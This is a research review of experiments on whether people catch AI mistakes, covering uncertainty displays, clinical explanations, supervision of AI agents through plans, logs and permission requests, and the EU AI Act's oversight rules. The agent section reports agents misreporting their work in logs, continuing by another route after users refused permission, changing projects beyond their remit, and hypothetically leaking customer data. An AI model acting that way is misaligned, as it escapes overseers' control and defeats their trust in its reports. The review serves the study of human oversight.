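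Showing uncertainty scores for reasoning steps didn't change how much people agreed with the AI, but it made them check outside sources less. They opened links for 32% of answers, compared with 56% when no uncertainty was shown, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They also became less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that the diagram made people feel they could judge the answer without leaving the page. One participant didn't check because the AI seemed to have summarised everything important.

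Accuracy was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the scoring method, because the word shading used token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model how uncertain it was. The scores would also have limited how well any display worked, since the uncertainty reported by models is often low when they are wrong.

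### Reminders compared with highlights

The experiment by Bo and colleagues allows a comparison between highlights and a plain reminder to verify the information. For the law school questions, the published rates cover cases where people's first answer differed from the AI's:

| Advice from the AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
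| With a reminder | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The reminder worked best, although it was the same for right and wrong advice. Like the randomly placed hedges, it could help only by making people examine the advice more carefully. Highlights mostly made people follow less advice, whether it was right or wrong. Leaving the answer out seems to have helped people somewhat to tell right advice from wrong, but that gain was not significant on the researchers' own measure. Each row is based on only about 170 decisions.

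People also took longer over highlighted advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. On the law questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. The researchers told people that the colours meant "uncertain" but not that they came from token probabilities, so people may have read a red word as a doubtful fact.

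When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, highlights made them less willing to adopt the AI's number in full. They fully adopted 30% of helpful estimates with highlights and 47% without, and 23% of unhelpful estimates with highlights and 32% without. Highlights again seem to have lowered acceptance overall rather than helped people tell helpful estimates from unhelpful ones.

### Frequencies, grids and dots

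Research on medical risk has tested other ways to show uncertainty. Suppose an AI checks photographs of moles. Here is the same invented information in two formats:

- **Percentages:** 1% of the moles are cancerous. The AI flags 90% of cancerous moles and 9% of harmless ones.
- **Natural frequencies:** Of 1,000 moles, 10 are cancerous, and the AI flags 9 of them. It also flags 89 of the 990 harmless ones.

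How likely is it that a flagged mole is cancerous? With percentages, the reader has to apply Bayes' rule:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 9%

With natural frequencies, the reader only has to see that 9 of the 98 flagged moles are cancerous, which gives the same 9%. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that natural frequencies help people solve such problems. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 24% of answers were right with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities, so most were still wrong.

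An icon array shows a frequency as a picture. For the flagged moles, it could be a grid of 98 dots with 9 coloured. Readers can see the harmless cases as well as the dangerous ones, and studies of medical risk have found that this particularly helps people who find numbers difficult.

Neither format would help a doctor decide which flagged moles are harmless, because every flagged mole has the same 9% risk. Either format could correct a doctor who believed that a flag meant a 90% chance of cancer, which would change the doctor's threshold for accepting a flag. To help the doctor tell harmless moles from cancerous ones, the display would need a different number for each mole. The scores out of ten in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment varied from case to case, but they didn't make people's decisions more accurate.

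An AI can give an interval with a numerical estimate. It might value a house at 300,000 euros, with a 90% chance that the true price is between 250,000 and 370,000. The interval alone doesn't show which prices within it are most likely. Kim and colleagues also point out that even experts often misread charts and numbers that express uncertainty, including the error bars that scientists use.

A quantile dot plot shows more of the forecast. For the house, it might have 20 dots along a line of prices, with each dot standing for a 5% chance. If three dots lie below 260,000 euros, the reader can count them and work out that there is a 15% chance of a price below that.

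In 2018 Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested such plots on people deciding when to leave for a bus. People who saw plots with 50 dots earned about 97% of the best possible score, roughly five points more than people who saw no uncertainty. The plots improved decisions, but the task was to choose a departure time from a forecast, not to judge whether an answer was right.

The tests on AI advice are less conclusive. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which dot plots made people slow down and think more analytically about an AI's house valuations. Villavicencio and colleagues mention one study in which ranked levels of uncertainty led people to use a model more appropriately, and another in which people performed better when a chart showed uncertainty as distance between cases. Slowing down or performing better doesn't by itself show that people got better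 at telling right advice from wrong, since they may only have changed how much advice they accepted.

### Explaining where the doubt comes from

Words can tell a reader what to check, which a score, colour or chart seldom does. Suppose an AI gives 60% confidence to its claim that a city doubled its bus fares. It could add that fares rose from 2 to 4 euros according to one report, but only for single tickets according to another. The reader would then know to check whether the price of a monthly pass also doubled.

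*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduced CLUE, a method for explaining a language model's uncertainty when it checks a claim. It finds phrases in the claim and its evidence that agree or conflict, then guides the model to explain how they affect its certainty. People rated these explanations as more helpful and informative than ones from an ordinary prompt, but the ratings don't show whether the explanations helped them catch more errors.

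*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares two versions of CLUE. The researchers inserted words into the claim or evidence and checked whether the explanation mentioned the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. Explanations that did were more likely to be faithful. The version that adjusted the model's internal attention to the selected phrases did better on this test, but people found the other version, which only described the phrases in the prompt, more helpful.

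Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use AI explanations when they check facts. Participants saw a claim, the AI's verdict and its level of certainty, and decided whether to accept the verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the uncertainty. Everyone could click to open two passages of evidence. Participants found the two kinds of explanation about equally useful. The main results concern what people consulted, and they don't establish that either kind of explanation helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

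People relied mostly on the evidence. About 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. This is far more checking than researchers have seen with ordinary links, probably because the passages were already selected and one click away. Participants used the evidence less often when they had an explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed incomplete or wrong. They also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although Warren had deliberately removed the sources' names. Readers who don't know where two conflicting passages came from have little basis for choosing between them.

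## Do experts use explanations and confidence scores better than other people?

Most participants in experiments on AI advice have no training in the task, so they often can't tell whether a highlighted word or region is a good reason for an answer, which specialists are better placed to judge. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results also suggest that specialists could benefit more, because combining people with an AI worked best when the people were more accurate than the AI. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in medicine.

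### What a specialist sees in a highlight

Suppose an AI classifies a mole as melanoma and highlights its lower left edge. A dermatologist knows which signs of melanoma to look for there, and finding none would be a reason to doubt the AI. But Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature will assume that the AI used it. The highlight shows only which area influenced the AI's classification, and the AI may have reacted to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark there. A layperson is less likely to make this mistake because they wouldn't recognise the feature.

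An expert can also mistake an AI's good reason for a bad one. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, found that their AI gave unusual weight to the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sunlight. Sun damage in that skin is a real clue, but doctors tend to examine the growth itself, so the AI's focus could look like an error. When the researchers taught medical students to look for the damage, the students recognised 47.3% of these growths, up from 32.5%.

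Some explanations let experts check only part of an AI's reasoning. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists said that one type of explanation helped them to verify individual lesions on cancer scans, but not to judge how the AI had used those lesions to decide how far the cancer had spread.

### Highlights from a biased model

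*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlights help clinicians recognize a faulty AI. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

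Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older, according to a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas the model had used.

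| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This could have warned clinicians about the bias, but the heatmaps didn't reliably help them. The difference in accuracy between clinicians who saw heatmaps and those who didn't could be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which would undo nearly two thirds of the harm from the biased models.

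One difficulty was that clinicians had to work out what the highlighted area meant. For example, a heatmap can highlight the bones without showing that the model is using them to estimate the patient's age.

### Choosing antidepressants

Explanations didn't protect specialists from bad treatment advice either. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). The clinicians made five choices alone and 12 with a recommendation from a simulated AI, which was wrong in four of the 12.

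| Explanation | Average score, AI right | Average score, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Empty statement about the data used | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Details of the patient's history that influenced the AI | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prescribing rules written by experts | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Clinicians scored 0.36 without advice and significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with details of the patient's history. But their scores didn't differ significantly between the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that these details were worse than no explanation.

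The clinicians also made little use of good advice. They would have scored 0.67 if they had followed every recommendation, but they averaged 0.36 with the AI, the same as without it. The experts' opinions determined which choices counted as correct, and nobody measured whether patients would have recovered.

### Beginners gain more from skin-cancer AI

Tschandl and colleagues compared doctors with different amounts of experience. Their 302 participants, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed images of skin growths before and after seeing an AI's output. When the AI gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Accuracy on this task didn't improve when the AI instead gave a single probability of cancer or showed similar images with known diagnoses.

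The least experienced participants gained most. They changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, while experts changed 14.7%. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports the same pattern for 41 clinicians who saw an AI's probabilities. Accuracy rose by 17% for clinicians with low competence, 12% for those with medium competence and 6% for those with high competence.

Copying the AI would help beginners more than experts, so beginners' larger gains don't show that they judge its advice better. In the 2025 experiment, the AI alone was right 81% of the time, and clinicians using it were right 80% of the time.

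Tschandl and colleagues simulated a faulty AI by altering its probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis whenever it had been right. The median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5% to a loss of 6.3%, and the faulty AI could mislead doctors at every level of experience.

In a 2024 experiment by Chanda and colleagues, an AI explained its diagnoses by naming the signs of melanoma it had found and outlining them on the image. The 116 clinicians were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's diagnosis alone and 73.2% with explanations as well, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. They agreed with 63.0% of the AI's wrong diagnoses without explanations and 67.9% with them, which could also be due to chance.

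In a later experiment with an improved AI, 76 dermatologists did diagnose melanoma more accurately when they saw explanations, improving from 79.9% to 82.7% (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). This AI showed only the explanation it was most confident in, which the researchers think may have made it less confusing. But the dermatologists saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images twice.

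In the 2024 experiment, clinicians who used dermoscopy (examining skin with a special magnifier) more regularly gained slightly more from explanations (correlation 0.2). In the 2025 experiment, there was effectively no correlation between years of experience and gain (−0.08). The results may differ because the experiments measured experience differently, or the earlier result may have been chance.

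### Specialists and other doctors reading X-rays

Two experiments gave radiologists and other doctors the same X-rays. In the first, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), the advice was always right. Marking the abnormality on the image raised accuracy by 5.7 points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine and by 3.4 points among radiologists.

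Only the gain for non-radiologists was significant, but this doesn't show that they benefited more than radiologists. Going by the published p-values, a difference of this size between the two groups would arise by chance about half the time. The experiment also can't show whether markings help doctors reject errors, because it included no errors. In *Do as AI say* (2021), an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors followed AI advice as often as human advice, even when they rated the AI advice as worse.

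The other experiment included wrong advice. In it, 132 radiologists and 88 other doctors each got eight chest X-rays, with simulated AI advice that was right on six. Some doctors saw boxes around the important areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named.

| | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

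Boxes helped doctors significantly when the AI was right, but the small difference when it was wrong could be chance. Doctors agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw boxes, whether the AI was right or wrong. Every doctor saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes were better than the AI's answer alone.

The AI also stated its confidence. When its advice was right, the boxes helped radiologists only if its confidence was low, and helped the other doctors only if it was high. Radiologists may have used the boxes to check low-confidence advice, while the other doctors may have found confident advice more convincing when it came with a precise box. This pattern needs confirmation because it depends on three factors at once and was barely statistically significant. The researchers chose the confidence scores at random, so neither group could have used them to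 detect errors.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) found a clearer benefit for specialists. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 X-rays. The average of their accuracy on diseased lungs and their accuracy on healthy lungs was 83.8% for those whose AI explained its output and 79.1% for those whose AI didn't. Both groups detected disease 90.4% of the time, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. The averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy lungs with explanations and 68% without.

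Explanations added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons in an experiment described by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review. The neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlights explaining it. The increase from adding highlights wasn't significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

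### Radiologists and a language model's reasons

A language model can describe its reasoning in medical terms, which a specialist can compare with the scan. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, a much older model than today's best, in one of three formats:

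| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the last column gives two figures, the lower one is for cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct, and the higher one is for cases where both were wrong.

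Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was significant. But radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they saw the diagnosis alone (last column). This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

Some of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning had no significant advantage on cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. But this comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, and reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis of all cases that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy.

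Doctors commonly list several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. But when GPT-4's top suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list followed it far more often than those who saw other formats. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so some of this difference may be because the cases it got wrong in the list format were harder.

### How close the experiments came to real care

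These experiments used stored images and written cases. Tschandl and colleagues came closest to real care by asking dermatologists to reconsider suspicious growths on patients they had already treated. The dermatologists didn't know the patients were their own, and this time they saw the AI's probabilities. They switched from removal to monitoring for seven of 45 benign growths. This suggests AI could prevent some unnecessary operations, but only 11 dermatologists took part and the new decisions didn't affect anyone's treatment.

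Doctors might check an AI more carefully in a clinic than in an experiment because they are responsible for a patient, or less carefully because they are short of time. Half of the images in Chanda and colleagues' 2025 experiment were melanomas, while most growths that dermatologists see are harmless. An explanation that makes doctors agree more readily with a diagnosis of melanoma would cause more false alarms in a clinic than in the experiment.

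### Thinking style, numbers and knowledge of AI

People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, making people think before they saw the AI's advice seemed to help mainly those who scored high on this trait.

One of the main research questions in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) was whether need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, affects how people use AI help. In the study, 288 people judged loan applications with different kinds of AI help, including four types of explanation. People with high and low need for cognition didn't differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. Both groups paid most attention to the application's details, then to the explanation, and least to the AI's prediction,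 confidence and accuracy.

Cau and Spano suspect that the trait matters less when a task is complex. They deliberately avoided making people decide before seeing the advice, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. But differences between subgroups are easy to find by chance. If a researcher makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false positive is:

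1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The evidence on whether knowing about AI helps is mixed. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all. Clinicians with greater familiarity were more confident and rated the AI as more useful, but they were less accurate, perhaps partly because they ignored recommendations that were right two thirds of the time.

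In Gaube and colleagues' 2023 experiment, doctors who said they knew more about AI were more accurate. Radiologists also rated their own knowledge of AI more highly, which may explain the result. Both findings are correlations with self-rated knowledge, so they don't show what effect training in AI would have.

In 2012 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and colleagues found that people who were good at reading graphs understood health information better from pictures, while people who were poor at reading graphs did better with numbers. The researchers didn't test whether either format helped people catch an AI's mistakes.

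### Confidence in one's own judgment

Tschandl and colleagues found that experts improved by 13.4% when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, but not when they were confident. They suggest that confident experts ignore the AI. An invented example shows why this could work. A dermatologist and an AI choose between two diagnoses and make independent errors, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The dermatologist is right 95% of the time when confident and 65% of the time when unsure. If they disagree, the chance that the dermatologist is right is:

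- **Confident:** (0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 83%
- **Unsure:** (0.65 × 0.20) ÷ (0.65 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.80) = 32%

The dermatologist should therefore keep a diagnosis they are confident in and accept the AI's answer when unsure. This works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and it was not for the clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment. Tschandl and colleagues' evidence is also weak, because the most experienced group had only 15 people and the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered.

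### Displays fitted to the user

Few experiments have tested displays that adapt to the user. In a card game run by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, adjusting the AI's confidence scores to fit players' own confidence improved their guesses only slightly. Buçinca and colleagues found that contrastive explanations helped people learn, but did not show that the explanations helped them reject wrong advice.

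Cau and Spano recommend fitting explanations to users' personalities, but they didn't test this, and their results don't support choosing explanations by users' need for cognition. A convincing test would randomly give some people a display chosen to fit their personality and others the display that works best on average. If the two groups were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, designers could use the same display for everyone.

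## Can people supervise AI agents by reading their plans and action logs?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. If someone asks it to buy museum tickets, it may search for the museum, choose a date, fill in a form and pay. A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can simply reject it, but a person who finds a mistake after an agent has paid may not get the money back. People can therefore supervise an agent at several points, and they see something different at each:

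| When the person steps in | What the person sees | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | A plan | Whether the agent will follow it, and choices that come up only later |
| Before a single action | A permission request, such as to delete a file | How the action fits into the rest of the task |
| During the work | A live view or a running log | Options the agent didn't consider |
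| After the work | The result, such as a full shopping cart or a finished program | How the agent got there and what else it changed |

Mistakes are hard to find in a long chain of steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, whatever happened on the others. The chance that all 50 are right is:

0.99⁵⁰ = 61%

Almost any step that a supervisor looks at will be fine, yet 39% of the tasks will contain a mistake.

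### Small errors in a long log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The ordinary display showed the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and found the display long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but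 the cart contained only two.

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
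| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. The flowchart may have done worst because the agent's process seemed reasonable, a reason participants often gave when they accepted a wrong answer. But an agent can visit the right website, follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price. However, some participants felt lost when they saw the specification without the process, and they opened the full log more often than with the other summaries.

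For the third study, the researchers therefore combined the specification with the full log. People could click on a requirement to see the relevant text and screenshot, and a coloured mark showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants judged answers from an agent that ran on GPT-5, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged correctly 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, which is not a meaningful difference.

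Judging from the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The four-point difference came entirely from right answers, since people rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgment with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The differences in time and confidence are uncertain because there were so few participants.

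The coloured marks may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick for any requirement the log wrongly recorded as met. The new display made that account easier to search but gave people no independent evidence.

### Programs that pass their checks

A programmer who works with a coding agent can run the code as well as read about it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well this works with 36 people, who each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, meaning it failed automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect.

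Participants easily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), with rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and most people did look further. But their extra checks often couldn't have exposed the defect:

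| What people did | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, such as by reading the code. In 23 cases, people did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the example again might not reveal this, but testing a 50-euro charge followed by a 50-euro refund would, because the bill should be zero.

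Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often gave agents long tasks were no better at fixing them than people who seldom did.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their programs had worked. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Some people may also have become more suspicious of all the code, right or wrong. One participant reported expecting "a trap" in the second round.

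A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect needs confirmation.

### Approving a plan

Catching a mistake in a plan takes less effort than catching it in finished work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the same company, about how they supervise coding agents. Many put a lot of work into the early stages, setting limits, writing plans with the agent, and dividing large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

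Some developers then used the plan as a shortcut when reviewing the code. If the plan looked good, they assumed the agent had followed it and the code was good too. But a plan describes only what the agent is supposed to do. One developer recalled an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could edit an AI agent's plan for everyday tasks, such as arranging a trip, before the agent carried it out step by step. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the study as showing that involving users in planning does not support appropriate trust. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model.

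Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept AI advice, can also be applied to plans. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

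People who answered questions about assumptions overlooked the fewest planted errors, and those who answered "what if" questions overlooked the most. Only these two groups differed significantly in overreliance, so the experiment doesn't show that questions about assumptions are better than no questions.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, asking questions about assumptions was linked to *less* accurate feedback than asking none. Accuracy was also higher on tasks with errors, whereas in the raw results it was lower. The analysis may have counted right judgments as wrong and wrong ones as right, which could explain both reversals.

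Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that users found "what if" questions more helpful than questions about assumptions, but the evidence is weak. Ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly, and the group that answered both gave the highest ratings. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each kind, six preferred the questions about assumptions and four preferred "what if".

### Watching an agent at work

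Someone who watches an agent can stop it before it does harm. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with boxes already ticked or important terms hidden. Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator and could stop it if they disagreed.

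People avoided harmful default settings 33% of the time when they did the tasks themselves and 80% of the time when they supervised the agent. The paper reports an improvement for 14 of 16 kinds of manipulation, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. Operator avoided some manipulations without help, so human supervision doesn't account for all of the improvement. Supervisors also tended to stop the agent whenever it did something unexpected. That works well when every website is manipulative, but it could interrupt a lot of useful work on ordinary websites.

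People reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations when supervising an agent than when working alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." A log also leaves out the alternatives, because it describes only the steps the agent took.

### Approving single actions

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they checked more carefully when the agent wanted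 to write or delete something or gain wider access to the computer.

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. That rate alone isn't evidence of overreliance, because most requests may be harmless.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. One group approved or refused each action, and another left the decisions to a model that reviewed the actions. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence.

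The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, although only the difference from approving each action was statistically reliable. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, users had approved 133 when the agent asked for permission. For actions involving private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and ten chose "never", although "never" would have blocked all the overreach in that category without blocking anything useful. In three other categories, "never" would also have blocked actions that the task required.

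Refusing an agent's request may not stop it either. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Another practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too.

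### Checking the result

A supervisor can often learn more by checking the result than by reading how the agent produced it. In the shopping example, counting the items in the cart would have exposed the mistake in the log. One such check can also cover many steps. If supervisors decide what to check before they see the agent's work, a reasonable-sounding process is less likely to influence them.

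The value of a test depends on which errors it can expose. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a defect and the tests find half of these. Of the 90 programs that pass, ten (11%) are still faulty. Running the same tests again would find no more defects. If a new test of a different requirement finds five of the remaining ten, only five of the 85 programs that pass are faulty, or 6%. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is safe only if the tests cover everything that matters. If the agent also writes the tests, they can contain the same misunderstanding as the program.

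Stated requirements have a similar limit, because people often don't know in advance what they need to specify. In Magentic-UI's task, aquarium prices varied by day and were lower for state residents. The agent assumed the family lived out of state, and only two participants noticed. A list of assumptions can alert a supervisor to such choices, but only if it includes them.

The final result can also look perfect when the agent has done something harmful on the way, such as sending customer data to an outside service while writing a report. To detect this, a supervisor needs a record of the files and websites the agent used, preferably made by the computer system rather than the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of practitioners wanted a permanent record of this kind, and 46% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed.

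Checking afterwards is too late when a payment or deletion can't be reversed. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests state whether an action can be undone, and that systems keep their strongest warnings for actions that can't. This would also reduce the number of requests that need close attention, but the researchers have not tested whether people would then refuse the requests they should.

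## What does the law require, and does the evidence support it?

Laws that require AI systems to be explained or supervised serve several purposes. An explanation can help people contest decisions about them, auditors examine a whole system, or users catch a wrong answer before acting on it. Most experiments on AI advice test only whether users catch wrong answers.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use it.

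Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 13 doesn't require an explanation of every output.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

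For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the law requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though it can waive this for police and border control. If each person misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. But if the same lookalikes fool both people, the two together will still miss 40%.

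Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when a decision based on the output of an Annex III system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Most AI for medical diagnosis falls under Annex I, so Article 86 doesn't cover it.

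In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the digital omnibus on AI. The reason given in the regulation is delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

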